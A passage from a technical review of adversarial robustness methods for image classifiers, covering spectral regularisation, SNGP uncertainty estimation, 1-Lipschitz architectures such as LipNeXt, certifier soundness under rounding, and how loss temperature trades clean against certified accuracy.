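The penalty on every layer may spend much of its effort in the wrong place. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, split a network into a feature map Φ(x) and a last linear layer with rows w_c, one per class. In the space of features, the boundary between the true class c and a rival k is flat, and its distance from Φ(x) is

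(w_c − w_k)·Φ(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

The distance to the decision boundary in feature space, divided by the largest slope of the feature map near x, gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in input space. The scale of the last layer's weights cancels in this bound, so Yang and colleagues penalise the squared spectral norms of all layers except the last. Multiplying all the features by the same factor would also leave the bound unchanged, so this penalty removes only part of the problem.

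In a toy task with four points in the plane, penalising every layer mostly shrank the last layer and hardly moved the boundary. The new penalty, which leaves out the last layer, moved the boundary away from the points. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, it also increased the boundary distance more and reduced accuracy less than penalising every layer did. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, however, the two penalties performed about equally well. Both gave a modest gain, mainly for images that had been close to the boundary.

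The method matters most for networks that learn features on one task and receive a new last layer for another. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but those trained with the penalty on ImageNet had substantially larger boundary distances. Adding the penalty during adaptation usually reduced the distance. The gain was small with Barlow Twins, which learns features without labels.

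Yang and colleagues measured distance with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted class to search for the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. The search may miss the nearest such point, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones. The team did not compare its penalty with adversarial training.

### Distance from the training data as a guide to confidence

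Spectral normalisation is also used where the network must stay sensitive to its input. An ordinary classifier grows more confident as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even if the input also moves away from all the training data. In the earlier example with logit difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the confidence is 0.88 at (1, 1) and practically 1 at (100, 100), whether or not the training data included any inputs near (100, 100).

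In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) first consider how a classifier should predict if nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs. To minimise the worst-case Brier score, it should average its usual prediction with a uniform one, weighting the usual prediction by the probability that the input resembles the training data and the uniform one by the remainder. With ten classes, a usual confidence of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5, the resulting confidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This requires the network to measure how far an input is from its training data.

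Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes two parts of the network. The hidden layers must roughly preserve distances, so that

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

where h(x) is the hidden representation and L₁ is above zero. The lower limit stops the network from mapping an unfamiliar input onto a familiar one. Residual networks make it attainable because each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the block changes any distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Spectral normalisation keeps α small. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, though. With α = 0.9, ten blocks guarantee only a factor between 10⁻¹⁰ and about 613.

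The second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. SNGP passes h(x) through fixed random cosine functions to get a feature vector φ, and learns only the weights that turn φ into logits. For each class, the uncertainty about these weights has the inverse covariance matrix

I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ

summed over the training inputs, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of that class. Suppose 90 training inputs share one feature vector of length 1 and each has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.1. The matrix entry in that direction is then 1 + 9 = 10, so the logit's variance there is 0.1. An unfamiliar input with a feature vector at right angles to it keeps a variance of 1. By default, SNGP uses this variance to scale the logits down, which works much like a separate temperature for each input.

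Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with the language model BERT on a dataset of chatbot requests. They found it competitive in accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. An extended account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), presents it as a practical baseline that changes ordinary training little, rather than as a better approximation to an exact Gaussian process. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one network. The main limitation the survey gives is that a single network, unlike an ensemble, can't capture the disagreement between networks that fit the same data.

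This kind of uncertainty offers little protection against adversarial examples. An adversarial example lies very close to a real image, and if the upper limit L₂ is small, their hidden representations are close too. The variance therefore stays low and does not reduce SNGP's confidence, even when the small change has moved the input across a decision boundary.

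## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

Spectral normalisation makes a network less steep, but the usual estimates of the layers' norms can be too low to prove a bound on its Lipschitz constant. Other networks are built so that their Lipschitz constant is at most 1, whatever parameters they learn. The margin at an input then guarantees a radius within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters and achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier networks of this kind.

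### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose a network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most L and predicts class i at an input x. A change δ to the input moves the logits by some vector Δ, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. For any rival class j, the difference zᵢ − zⱼ changes by Δᵢ − Δⱼ. As in the earlier bound based on the Jacobian's spectral norm, this is at most √2 times the length of Δ, so

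|Δᵢ − Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

Class j can't overtake class i while the right-hand side is smaller than zᵢ − zⱼ. The margin is the smallest of these differences over all rivals, so no change shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

alters the prediction. With L = 1, a margin of 0.34 guarantees the radius of 0.24 mentioned earlier. Unlike the first-order bound, this guarantee involves no approximation, but it still covers only stability, not correctness. With L = 1, certifying an image at the common budget of 36/255 takes a margin of 0.20, and certifying it at a budget of 1 takes a margin of 1.41.

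The factor √2 · L can be larger than necessary. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. It multiplies the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. If those rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the difference has length 0.89. The matrix made of the two rows has a spectral norm of 1.265, so the general formula would use √2 × 1.265 ≈ 1.79. The separate constant doubles the certified radius in this case.

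Either version takes a single forward pass, since the constants are fixed in advance. The main alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, note that smoothing can need as many as 100,000 samples per input, and that researchers typically accept a false-certificate rate of around 0.1%.

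### Why the layers should preserve length

Keeping every layer's spectral norm at 1 is enough for a valid certificate, but the certified radius may be tiny. The earlier example multiplied diag(2, ½) by diag(½, 2). Dividing each matrix by its norm gives diag(1, ¼) and diag(¼, 1), whose product shrinks every vector to a quarter of its length. This shrinks the margins fourfold, but the certificate still divides them by the product bound of 1. Ten such pairs of layers would shrink the margins by a factor of about a million.

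Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for these matrices.

Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case for two classes. The network computes a single score whose sign decides the class, and the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The size of the score therefore never exceeds the input's distance to the decision boundary, so it can serve as a certified distance. If its size falls at a rate of 1 all the way to the nearest boundary point, the two are equal and the certificate is exact.

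### Three ways to obtain orthogonal weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty. For each weight matrix they add

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

to the training loss. With β and the step size both equal to ½, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But training can afford only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away. They end up close to orthogonal, without an exact limit on the Lipschitz constant.

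The constant is even less certain if training checks it only at sampled points. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add Gaussian noise to training images and penalise the network when its internal representation moves too far in response. On MNIST, their best network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of networks trained without this penalty essentially collapsed. They describe this robustness as empirical because a limit that holds for random samples may fail in the worst direction.

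A parameterisation removes the doubt. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ returns an admissible matrix for every θ. The Cayley transform is one such map. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The inverse always exists for a skew-symmetric A. Transposing W and using Aᵀ = −A gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), so

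WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

because I + A and I − A can change places. For example, let θ have rows (2, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns any skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. For the same A it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, in the opposite direction.

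BRONet, the 2025 network of Lai and colleagues whose certified and attacked accuracies appeared earlier, uses reflections:

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. If θ is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. θ must have fewer columns than rows, since a square invertible θ would always give W = −I. The matrix to invert is therefore smaller than W.

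AOL, a 2022 method by Prach and Lampert, only rescales the columns of the parameter matrix θ so that the resulting matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. It doesn't force the matrix to be orthogonal, but Hu and colleagues report that trained AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal.

If a convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits it into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. The Cayley and BRONet layers apply their maps to each of these matrices. The resulting matrices preserve length, as does a suitably scaled Fourier transform, so the whole convolution does too. But each layer has to transform its input into frequencies and back, even after training. During training, every parameterised layer must also evaluate the map and differentiate through it at each step.

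Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices puts the constraint into the update rule instead. Training starts from an orthogonal W and computes the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W. It then forms

S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2

and replaces W by W·exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate. S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. Suppose W is the two-by-two identity, G has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and η = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), whose spectral norm is 1.05. The modified step gives a rotation by 0.05 radians, whose norm is exactly 1. The network needs no extra map in its forward or backward pass. LipNeXt uses this approach.

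### What ReLU loses, and two remedies

Activations can reduce a network's slope even when the weights do not. A ReLU unit that is off sets its component of the gradient to zero. If the gradient at two units is (0.6, 0.8) and the second unit is off, the gradient's length drops from 1 to 0.6. A network whose ten layers each kept half of the squared length would have a slope of only 1/32, so its margins could grow by at most 1/32 per unit of distance in the input.

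The absolute value function shows how this limits what a network can compute. It equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which uses the weights (1, −1) in one layer and (1, 1) in the next, each with norm √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2, which is half as steep as the constraint allows.

In 2019, Anil and colleagues proposed a different activation, GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is also called MinMax, and a network can use it to compute |x| with two layers of norm 1. The first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer combines the results with weights (1, −1)/√2. Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function that satisfies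 the same Lipschitz limit. The proof concerns ℓ∞ distances, and Brau and colleagues caution that it doesn't carry over immediately to ℓ2.

Residual layers offer a way to keep ReLU. An ordinary skip connection adds the constants of its two branches, so its constant can exceed 1. CPL, a layer from 2022, avoids this by using the same weights twice, once on each side of the activation:

x − (2/‖θ‖₂²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b)

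The layer's derivative is I − 2P, where P = θᵀDθ/‖θ‖₂² and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of P lie between 0 and 1, so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the layer can't make any input change larger. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has size 1 on both sides of zero. SLL, a variant from 2023, replaces the division by the squared norm with a scaling like AOL's, which doesn't require computing the spectral norm.

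In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Both approximation theorems cover only networks with one output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for a classifier with several logits.

### LipNeXt's layers

Optimisation on the orthogonal matrices suits ordinary matrix multiplication, but Brau and colleagues know of no version that acts directly on convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore designed LipNeXt without convolutions. They also left out attention, the operation that transformers use to combine image positions, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. A LipNeXt block receives a list of numbers, one per channel, at each position in the image, and processes it as follows:

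1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all its channels.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and three more sixteenths one position right, up and down. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The remaining three quarters of the channels stay in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which would undo the multiplication by R if nothing had moved.
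5. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix M and add a bias.
6. Replace the first three quarters of the channels by their absolute values and keep the rest. Hu and colleagues call this activation β-Abs, with β = 0.75.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel's values over all positions and passes these lengths to the classifier. The lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so this pooling also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

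Only the shift carries information between positions. In a network with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels, removing the shift reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that is false as stated. According to the theorem, a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues show that the entries must sum to 1 or −1 and that their squares must sum to 1, then wrongly conclude that only one entry can be non-zero. The entries ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ also meet both conditions, and on an image three pixels wide, a kernel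 with these entries in one row preserves all distances.

The theorem does hold when the image is large enough compared with the kernel. In one dimension, suppose the kernel's first and last non-zero entries lie s pixels apart, and two images each contain a single bright pixel, with those pixels also s apart. The images are orthogonal, and a linear map that preserves distances must keep them orthogonal. But the two outputs overlap at only one pixel, where the first entry meets the last, so their inner product is proportional to the product of those entries, which isn't zero. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, which rely only on the easy half of the theorem, that shifts preserve distances.

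The β-Abs activation is closely related to GroupSort. With β = 0.5, it becomes MinMax when placed between a rotation and its inverse. For the pair (1, 3), the rotation gives (−2, 4)/√2, the absolute value gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), the same pair in descending order. Taking an absolute value needs no comparison between channels, and β can be adjusted, but this had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 72.7% with MinMax, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with the absolute value applied to every channel.

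### Keeping billions of weights orthogonal

Computing a full matrix exponential for every weight matrix at every training step would take too long. But large networks train with small learning rates, so each update A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, add the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the quartic term for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential for larger norms.

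Cutting the series short makes the result slightly non-orthogonal. For a rotation by a small angle a, the three-term series stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). At a Frobenius norm of 0.05, the stretch is at most about two parts in ten million, so a thousand updates could add 0.02% to a layer's norm. To stop the errors from accumulating, the optimiser computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ at the end of each pass through the data and replaces W with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.9 points.

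The LipNeXt optimiser also adapts Lookahead, a technique that periodically moves the weights back to halfway between their current values and their values several steps earlier. Averaging orthogonal matrices directly would break the orthogonality constraint. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. The optimiser instead adds up the recent updates, halves the sum and applies the result to the earlier weights, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation. Leaving this step out lowered certified accuracy by 0.8 points.

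Implementations of the optimiser should follow the update formula rather than the printed pseudocode, which omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric. Without that step, the matrix exponential would generally not be orthogonal.

### Certified accuracy on small images

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks at three ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The last three columns show the certified accuracies.

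| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
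| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 21M | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136M | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
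| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The fairest comparison is between BRONet and the smaller LipNeXt, which are close in size. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy is nearly the same, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher at the three budgets, from smallest to largest. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 1 point lower, but its certified accuracy is 1.1 to 1.5 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, its certified accuracy is about 3 points higher at every budget.

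Hu and colleagues say an earlier network outperforms LipNeXt in only one case, AOL at 108/255 on CIFAR-10. But SLL also beats both LipNeXt networks there, and it equals the larger one on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. Both AOL and SLL have much lower clean accuracy than LipNeXt on CIFAR-10. The 256M LipNeXt network beats the 64M one on clean CIFAR-10 images and at 36/255, but scores 2.6 points lower at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

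Adding training images generated by a diffusion model reduces this problem and matters more than the choice of layer. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 42.5% to 54.5%. With generated images, seven earlier constructions, including Cayley, SLL and BRONet's reflections, all had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% at that budget, and 68.6% and 55.8% at the two larger ones, with 92.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it had 63.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% at the three budgets. BRONet's network, with 68 million parameters, had 61.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 49.1%, 37.7% and 27.2%. Since the LipNeXt is over seven times as large, this comparison can't separate the effect of its design from that of its size.

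### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for budgets of 36/255 and 1. The budget of 1 is common in work on randomised smoothing. Some of the same researchers had earlier built LiResNet, a residual network, using power iteration to estimate its layers' norms during training.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 network | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, budget-1 network | Certified at 1 |
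|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report an 8-point improvement at a budget of 1, but over a LiResNet with about one fortieth of the parameters. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet doesn't use generated images, but by only 0.5 points when it does. BRONet has about one twenty-third as many parameters, so better data can almost replace the added size at this budget.

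Increasing model size alone still helps. On 400 ImageNet classes at a budget of 1, widening a 32-block LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 blocks raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and doubling the depth again gave 26.8%. The claim that gains do not level off therefore fits the width results better than the depth results.

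LipNeXt can grow this large because each block uses only matrix multiplication, shifts and absolute values, which run well in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On the same hardware, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the 1B LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet without generated images.

Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so nobody knows how far true robust accuracy lies above the certified figures. They don't report variation between training runs either, so differences of half a point between networks may be due to chance.

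### When the certificate itself is wrong

All these guarantees depend on L being an upper bound, but power iteration approaches a norm from below. For diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, starting from (1, 1)/√2 gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. Using the first estimate instead of the true norm would inflate the certified radius by 26%. Using the second would inflate it by 2%, and the same error in each of ten layers would compound to 25%.

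Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a bound from above. It starts with A₀ = M and computes Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ repeatedly. Each step squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ)

For diag(2, 1), this bound is 2.24 before the first step, 2.03 after one and 2.00 after two. Stopping early makes a certificate smaller than necessary but never false. LipNeXt doesn't need norm estimates during training, because its update rule keeps the weights orthogonal apart from small numerical errors.

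False certificates can come from programming errors too. Tobler and colleagues found two in the published implementation of GloRo, the method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One could make the calculated Lipschitz constant too small for certain networks, and the other mishandled tied logits. Separately, rounding could reduce the constant to zero for a network with extremely small weights. On a network they built to trigger the first error, the software reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images. This demonstration shows how badly a certifier can fail when someone sets out to mislead it, but gives little indication of how often ordinary networks would be affected.

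Their solution is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The program computes norms by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it truncates them at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It then compares each difference between logits with the constant for that pair of classes. The proofs assume a few standard facts about matrices.

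The added safety reduced certified accuracy only slightly. On three fully connected networks, the verified figures were at most 0.22 percentage points below those from the GloRo software. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of predictions as stable for input changes of up to 0.3, only 1.72 points below the share that withstood the attacks Tobler and colleagues tried. Computing with exact fractions was slow, and the norms of the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to check.

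### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round after almost every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found pairs of inputs for which this rounding makes the verified program's certificates false. In ordinary 32-bit networks, these pairs were at most about two millionths apart, and a search at the usual budgets found no false certificates for test images. The danger is greater if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray added large numbers inside an MNIST network that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, but the search disproved 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual budget of 0.3. Similar changes to Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates.

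A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate term E to the condition for each rival class:

zᵢ − zⱼ > Lᵢⱼ · ε + E

Here Lᵢⱼ is the constant for that pair of classes, and E bounds the effect of rounding at the original input and everywhere within the budget. Murray calculates E layer by layer from worst-case rules for rounding. If a user can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic, the measured difference at an input gives a smaller E. On the three networks from the Dafny study, certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic changed as follows:

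| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, worst-case rounding | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the length of its input vectors, because rounding errors grow with that length. CIFAR-10's inputs are about 200 times as long as the budget. On a dataset of handwritten characters where that ratio was 35, a network of the same architecture lost less than 1 point. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking its rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

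These results leave open whether LipNeXt's certificates hold for the network as it runs. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, and Murray's method certified nothing even in a 16-bit format with more significant digits. The theory covers absolute values but not LipNeXt's final pooling, and it assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, which specialised chips often do not. Hu and colleagues give no bound on rounding error, and Brau and colleagues warn that, with low-precision training, whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. LipNeXt's published figures therefore hold for a network with exact arithmetic and exactly orthogonal weights. A strict guarantee for the network as it runs would need upper bounds on the norms of its stored weights and on its rounding errors.

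## Setting the margin when training a Lipschitz-bounded network

Lipschitz-bounded networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, but a 1-Lipschitz classifier can make the same decisions as any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant L, because dividing the logits by L changes neither the decisions nor the boundary distances. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument against the common view that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to classify well. The paper also reports that a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise.

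Accuracy falls instead because training minimises a loss, and dividing the logits by L changes the loss even though it changes no decision.

### How cross-entropy divides a limited margin

Suppose two inputs of different classes lie a distance D apart. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between the two classes' logits can change by at most √2 · D from one input to the other, so the two inputs' margins add up to at most √2 · D. An ordinary network isn't bound by this limit because its logits can keep growing during training. When Béthune and colleagues trained one on MNIST, its largest spectral norm grew about fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the loss determines how the limited total margin is divided between the two inputs.

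A small example shows how this can produce errors. Let a single score f with Lipschitz constant 1 decide the class by its sign, and let the training set contain nine negative examples at x = 0 and one positive example at x = 1. The score can rise by at most 1 between the two points, so the lowest cross-entropy comes from f(x) = x − b for some b. At temperature T the total loss is

9 · log(1 + e^(−b/T)) + log(1 + e^((b−1)/T))

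Any b between 0 and 1 classifies all ten examples correctly. But at T = 1 the loss is lowest at b = 2.34, which misclassifies the positive example, because the larger margin reduces the loss on the nine negative examples by more than it increases the loss on the positive one. At T = 1/8 the best b is 0.64, which classifies every example correctly. The best b stops misclassifying the positive example once T falls below about 0.35.

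Cross-entropy is nearly linear when logits are small. At a temperature of T = 1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.45 per unit of margin for an example with a margin of 0.2, and at 0.55 for an example misclassified by 0.2, so the two have almost equal influence on training. At T = 1/8, the rate is about five times as high for the misclassified example.

As the temperature rises further, minimising cross-entropy becomes equivalent to maximising the average margin, with errors counted as negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, every classifier that maximises the average margin has an error rate close to 50%.

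### Changing only the temperature

Béthune and colleagues trained the same 1.6-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, without data augmentation. Their τ multiplies the logits, so it is the inverse of the temperature here. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
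| 1/4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 1/2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best temperature rises with the perturbation budget, from 1/8 for clean accuracy to 2 for certified accuracy at 108/255. Clean accuracy is almost 12 points lower at the usual default of 1 than at 1/8. A temperature of 4 is worse than 2 in every column, so past some point raising the temperature lowers clean accuracy without improving certified accuracy.

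These certified figures are conservative because Béthune and colleagues bound each logit's slope separately, and so divide the margin by 2 instead of √2. Certificates understate robustness most at low temperatures. At T = 1/8 and a budget of 108/255, the network kept 38.8% accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack, but only 2.0% of images had a certificate. At T = 4, accuracy under attack was 35.1%, and 29.7% of images had a certificate.

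Low temperatures need more training data to give their full benefit in clean accuracy. With 2% of the training images, clean accuracy was 37.8% at T = 1/8 and 33.8% at T = 4. Using the full training set added 25 points at T = 1/8 but only 7 at T = 4.

Béthune and colleagues also argue that a 1-Lipschitz network can be any size without risk of overfitting, provided the required margin is suitable. Their bound on the number of training examples needed does not depend on the network's size, but it grows exponentially with the number of input components. For CIFAR-10 images and a margin of 0.2, the quantity that determines the bound exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰, so the bound offers no practical assurance. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger LipNeXt's loss of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to overfitting, which suggests that the risk is real.

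Finding a good temperature may not require a separate run for each value, because one run with a changing temperature could trace much of the trade-off. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues started one network at T = 1 and another at T = 1/4, then moved both gradually to T = 1/2. The networks ended with validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2%, and predicted the same class for 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature therefore seems to matter much more than the starting one.

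### Building the budget into the loss

Temperature controls how strongly training favours large margins, but it doesn't specify how large a margin a certificate needs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, brought that requirement into training. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, the loss subtracts an offset m from the true class's logit before computing cross-entropy, with

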